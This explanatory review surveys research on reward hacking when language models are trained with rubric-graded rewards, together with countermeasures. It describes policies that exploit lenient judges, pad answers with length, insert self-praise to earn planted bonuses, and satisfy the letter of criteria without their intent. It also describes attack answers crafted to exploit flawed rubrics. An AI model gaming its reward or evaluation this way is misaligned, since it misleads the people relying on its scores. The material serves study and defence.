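To find out how much such mistakes matter, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained it twice on each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded test answers on the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

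On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge matched the panel's majority verdict on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge matched it on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were lenient.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked for criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

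| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel considered most of the new credit the policy was getting undeserved. Larger policies had the same problem. With 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the medical figure still started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

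Training with the weak judge still helped at first. On medical test prompts, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the strong judge, HealthBench scores reached 0.316 by step 450.

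These declines are better evidence of reward hacking than the rising share of undeserved credits. Once a policy runs out of real improvements, the judge's ordinary mistakes will make up more of the new credits, even if the policy hasn't become any better at exploiting those mistakes.

The panel's verdicts may also be wrong. Measured against human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, the panel members had macro F1 scores of 79 to 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 75 to 76. The panel was no closer to the experts than the strong judge was, so some of the credits it rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved, though the contrast between the weak and strong judges is more reliable.

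The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure and the panel's reward peaked within 100 steps of each other. When given the rubric, the medical model scored 0.75 before any training, about twice its best score without the rubric after training with the weak judge. This suggests that the model could already meet most of the criteria, and that much of what it can learn from training is how to guess which criteria a rubric will contain.

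### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the credited answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound criterion met in part | 36.0% | Explains how to remove a tick and which later symptoms need a doctor | How to remove the tick |
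| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | States that both medicines contain paracetamol | Be careful when combining cold remedies |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | States that the vaccine protects people over 70 less well | Doctors recommend the vaccine for older people |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have gained more credit from weaknesses the judge already had, rather than from new ones.

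The judge was instructed to credit a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them, so unclear wording doesn't explain the first type of error. Splitting multi-part criteria into separate items would probably help, since the judge would then have to give a verdict on each part.

However, the instructions themselves made grading somewhat more lenient by letting an answer omit some of the examples that a criterion introduces with "such as", "for example" or "including". An answer could therefore meet the criterion "lists warning signs, including chest pain" without mentioning chest pain. The panel had the same instructions, so its verdicts wouldn't reveal this leniency.

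The measure also leaves out most disputes about what a criterion means. If a criterion has two reasonable readings and even one panel member shares the training judge's reading, the measure doesn't count the credit as undeserved. The panel probably seldom split this way, since each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria.

### When the rubric leaves things out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

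The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters on average, up from 2,086.

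The content of the rubrics may explain this. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, disclaimer or formatting style. Only 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric authors can easily list ten facts that belong in an answer but can't list every way it could mislead or go off topic.

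Another experiment had a similar result. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics written by people. They tested it on AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Its win rate rose from 30.0% to 46.4%, but after a statistical adjustment for length, it went from 28.2% to 28.0%. By this measure, the whole gain came from longer answers.

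A longer answer isn't always worse, but the instructions for judges working without rubrics somewhat favored shorter ones. They told judges to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors. On the correctness scale, one or two errors meant a 5 and three or four meant a 3, so a longer answer would score lower even if its claims were just as likely to be true. This may be roughly what happened, since when a prompt's answers met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more false claims but not a higher proportion of them. Some patients might prefer the longer answers anyway, but nobody asked people which they preferred.

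The fall in quality was also much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where judges working without a rubric rated the same trained model only 0.24 points lower overall than the original. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which give inclusion criteria 76.1% of the weight. But the model hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them, so a difference between the prompts seems a likelier explanation.

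HealthBench scores can also hide the problem. The trained model scored much higher on HealthBench's rubrics, even though judges without a rubric rated its answers slightly worse. A developer who checks one rubric with another may miss faults that neither covers.

### Judge, omission or wording

The judge's effect is the easiest to isolate, because the paired runs differed only in the judge. Overall quality, rated without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong judge. The better judge removed more than half of the decline in both fields. However, each combination had only one training run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

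*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a flaw in the judge can cause reward hacking by itself. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following or health prompts with an ordinary rubric reward, and planted a flaw by adding a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a particular feature. Depending on the run, the feature was certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a specific format. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary rubric reward fell or levelled off.

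The self-praise bonus did the most damage. Training on health prompts without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. Policies exploited a feature sooner if it was already more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. On instruction-following prompts, the odds of self-praise early in training were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began around step 478. The favored words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began around step 116. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that policies may first exploit the features most closely tied to real quality, such as extra length.

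The problems that remain after improving the judge are probably due largely to omissions in the rubrics, but the evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues show that inclusion criteria dominated the rubrics, that the policy met more of them, and that its answers became longer and less accurate overall. Training a second policy on rubrics that give more weight to avoiding faults would test the explanation directly, and they list this as a next step.

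The contribution of wording is the least certain. Shan and Shao argue that ambiguous and underspecified criteria are the main cause of what they call linguistic reward hacking, in which a model meets the letter of a criterion but not its intent. For example, it might write "I have ensured safety" without doing anything to ensure it. They describe this account as their own synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. The experiments with weak and strong judges can't test it because all the runs in each subject used the same wording.

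Faulty criteria can reward bad answers even when a judge applies them faithfully. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question demanded the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no trials on preventing infection. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model included an unambiguous but wrong criterion that gave full credit on prevention for "0.0%". An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that nobody could derive the figure scored 36.

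Across 150 such questions, an attacking model exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. These rates are uncertain because another model judged whether each attacking answer was dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics, changing only this checker raised the rate from 33.3% to either 66.7% or 75.6%, depending on the replacement. The study didn't train a policy, so it shows that the rubrics can be exploited but not that training would teach a model to exploit them.

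### Dropping criteria at random

If a policy succeeds by learning a few tricks that always earn a high reward, making the reward less predictable might help. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring a random 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step. The rewards for all the answers in a group are based on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. The method needs no extra grading and changes neither the judge nor the text of the rubric.

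The researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regrade answers to benchmark questions outside the training data. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Subject | Criteria used in each step | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
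| Science | All | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score but slowed the decline that followed. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. But for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy in medicine, dropping half the criteria made no difference to the later average. Each setting had only one run.

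The mathematics helps explain why the effect is limited. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, an answer's advantage is the sum of w × δ over the criteria, where δ is the answer's verdict minus the group's average verdict. If each criterion has a probability f of being dropped, the expected advantage is 1 − f times its full value. The rescaling cancels this factor, so on average dropout favors the same answers as before. What it adds is noise, with a variance of

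f × (1 − f) × the sum of w² × δ²

Dropping criteria at random makes an answer's advantage vary most when that advantage depends on a single criterion. Take two answers from different groups of ten, with every criterion weighted 1. The first is the only one in its group to meet a criterion, which gives it an advantage of 0.9. The second meets three criteria that seven of the ten in its group meet, for an advantage of 3 × 0.3, also 0.9. With half the criteria dropped at random, both have an expected advantage of 0.45, but the standard deviation is 0.45 for the first and 0.26 for the second.

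This kind of noise should slow a policy that is learning a trick for one criterion. It does less to slow a policy that is learning a template that partly satisfies many criteria, and it weakens the signal for an honest answer that meets one difficult criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues treat the argument as motivation rather than an established mechanism.

Repeated criteria weaken dropout further. If three criteria are nearly the same, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

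Rubric Dropout mainly addresses the slack a lenient judge creates. It can't add a criterion the rubric's author forgot, and the stronger judge's scores wouldn't reveal the omission, because that judge also graded with rubrics.

### Checking that the content is there

Another approach is to make the judge look for evidence before it gives credit. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) first tested how much credit depends on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet it. Of the answers each judge had credited when intact, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic remarks and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credit surprisingly little,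 although some edits may have left traces of it, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to include a question about where the patient lives. The answer instead includes a remark that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gives it credit.

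MetaRubric has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. The credit is the lowest of the three. If the answer about checkups got 0.9 for satisfaction, 0.1 for content and 0.8 for support, it would earn 0.1.

The same judge gives all three scores, so a judge that credits an answer with content it doesn't state may make the same mistake when checking for content. On some tasks, a second check partly guards against this. A small separate model reads only the policy's answer and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts that answer should contain. Part of the policy's reward depends on the test results.

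MetaRubric also changes the rubric between stages of training. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, and it rewrites criteria whose wording lets bad answers pass. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a rewrite only if the judge's verdicts on separate answers move closer to a reference panel's and a review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. This test is stricter than checking whether judges agree more with each other, because it compares the judge's verdicts with an outside reference, though the panel may still read the criteria differently from people.

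MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions with definite answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO with an unchanging judge. But other training algorithms that kept the original rubric achieved most of that gain. MetaRubric beat the best of these by only 0.2 to 1.8 points on PubMedQA. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult HealthBench questions, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.7 points. Each setting was run only once, so differences this small could easily be chance.

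For a 4-billion-parameter model, HealthBench-Hard scores fell by 1.22 points when the researchers removed the evidence checks and by 3.17 points when they froze both the rubric's wording and its weights.

However, clearer wording may not be the main benefit of revising the rubric. When Fan and Yoon trained a new copy of the model on the finished rubric without updating it further, the model scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.83 and below the 10.56 reached by ordinary training on the original rubric. If the revisions had only made the rubric clearer, the finished version would probably have done at least as well as the original. Fan and Yoon suggest that each revision helps because it targets the mistakes the model is making at that point in training.

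The effect of changing weights also seems to depend on how they are changed. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a different scheme, which gives more weight to criteria that separate the answers in a group. It did worse than leaving the weights alone, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

MetaRubric's evidence checks address judge error, especially credit for content an answer doesn't state, and its rewrites address loose wording. It deliberately keeps the original requirements, so it isn't designed to find missing ones.

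### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for flaws in a rubric before a model learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that attacks and repairs a rubric for up to seven rounds. One model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion despite a serious defect. If the answer gets full marks and another model confirms the defect, a third model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

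RubricArmor can repair both omissions and underspecified wording in a rubric. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the name. The repair adds a check on the location. In the other, a criterion asks for a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what the definition must say, so a wrong one passes. The repair adds the correct definition to the criterion.

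Writing actual bad answers was important. The researchers tested rubrics on pairs of answers, one known to be better, and counted how often the rubric gave the better one more points. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt did so 70.1% of the time on average. Revising them to address imagined defects, without writing an answer, raised this to 71.7%. The full method, which includes writing bad answers, reached 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

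Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small policies. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but often by a small margin. The smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.3% with RubricArmor and 22.8% with the best alternative. For the newest policy, the rates were 42.4% and 42.2%.

This is indirect evidence about reward hacking. RubricArmor did best on every measure that adjusted for length or style, which suggests that its policies weren't succeeding just by writing more. But the comparisons measure the quality of the final answers, not whether the reward diverged from true quality during training. An attacking model may also miss exploits that a policy would find after thousands of training steps. More precise criteria could also become easier to exploit, as Roy and colleagues found when they attacked their own specific rubrics.

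Some of the repairs may also compensate for a weak judge. A careful judge might fail a wrong definition of convergence even under the original criterion. Spelling out the right definition helps a weaker judge reach the same verdict, but it won't help if the judge credits the answer with a definition it never gives.

### Adding criteria during training

Rubric writers can't foresee every fault a policy will develop, so Rezaei and colleagues keep adding criteria during training. For each prompt, their system compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. A language model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. The system removes duplicates, and the policy then trains on both the original and new criteria. Eight comparisons produce about eight new criteria.

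This directly addresses omissions in the rubric. For example, a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide might only require the answer to mention that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility would then get the same full marks as one that stays on the subject. Comparing the two could lead to a criterion against unnecessary detail. One of the criteria the system actually produced was that the response avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

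Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far missing criteria can distort training. The size of the error in each update is at most

√(E‖∇ log π‖²) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

The first factor depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, not on the rubric's content. For a given policy, halving the missing weight therefore halves the largest possible error. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and that the judge grades each criterion correctly, so it covers omitted criteria but not judge error.

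The method improved on unchanging rubrics written by people, though again the size of the gain depends on whether one adjusts for length.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, unchanging | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Updated by comparison with the original policy | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Updated by comparison with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

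Most of the raw gain disappears after adjusting for length, but the remaining gain is still larger than the unchanging rubric's. Adding the same general requirements to every prompt gave a length-adjusted win rate of 30.3%, nearly as high as that of the version that used the previous policy. Its raw win rate was lower than that version's, at 44.4%.

The new criteria come from o3-mini, and no person checks whether the differences they reward are improvements, so the rubric may come to include the model's own preferences. The system also derives criteria only from differences between two answers. If both make the same false claim, comparing them does not reveal the need for a criterion against it.
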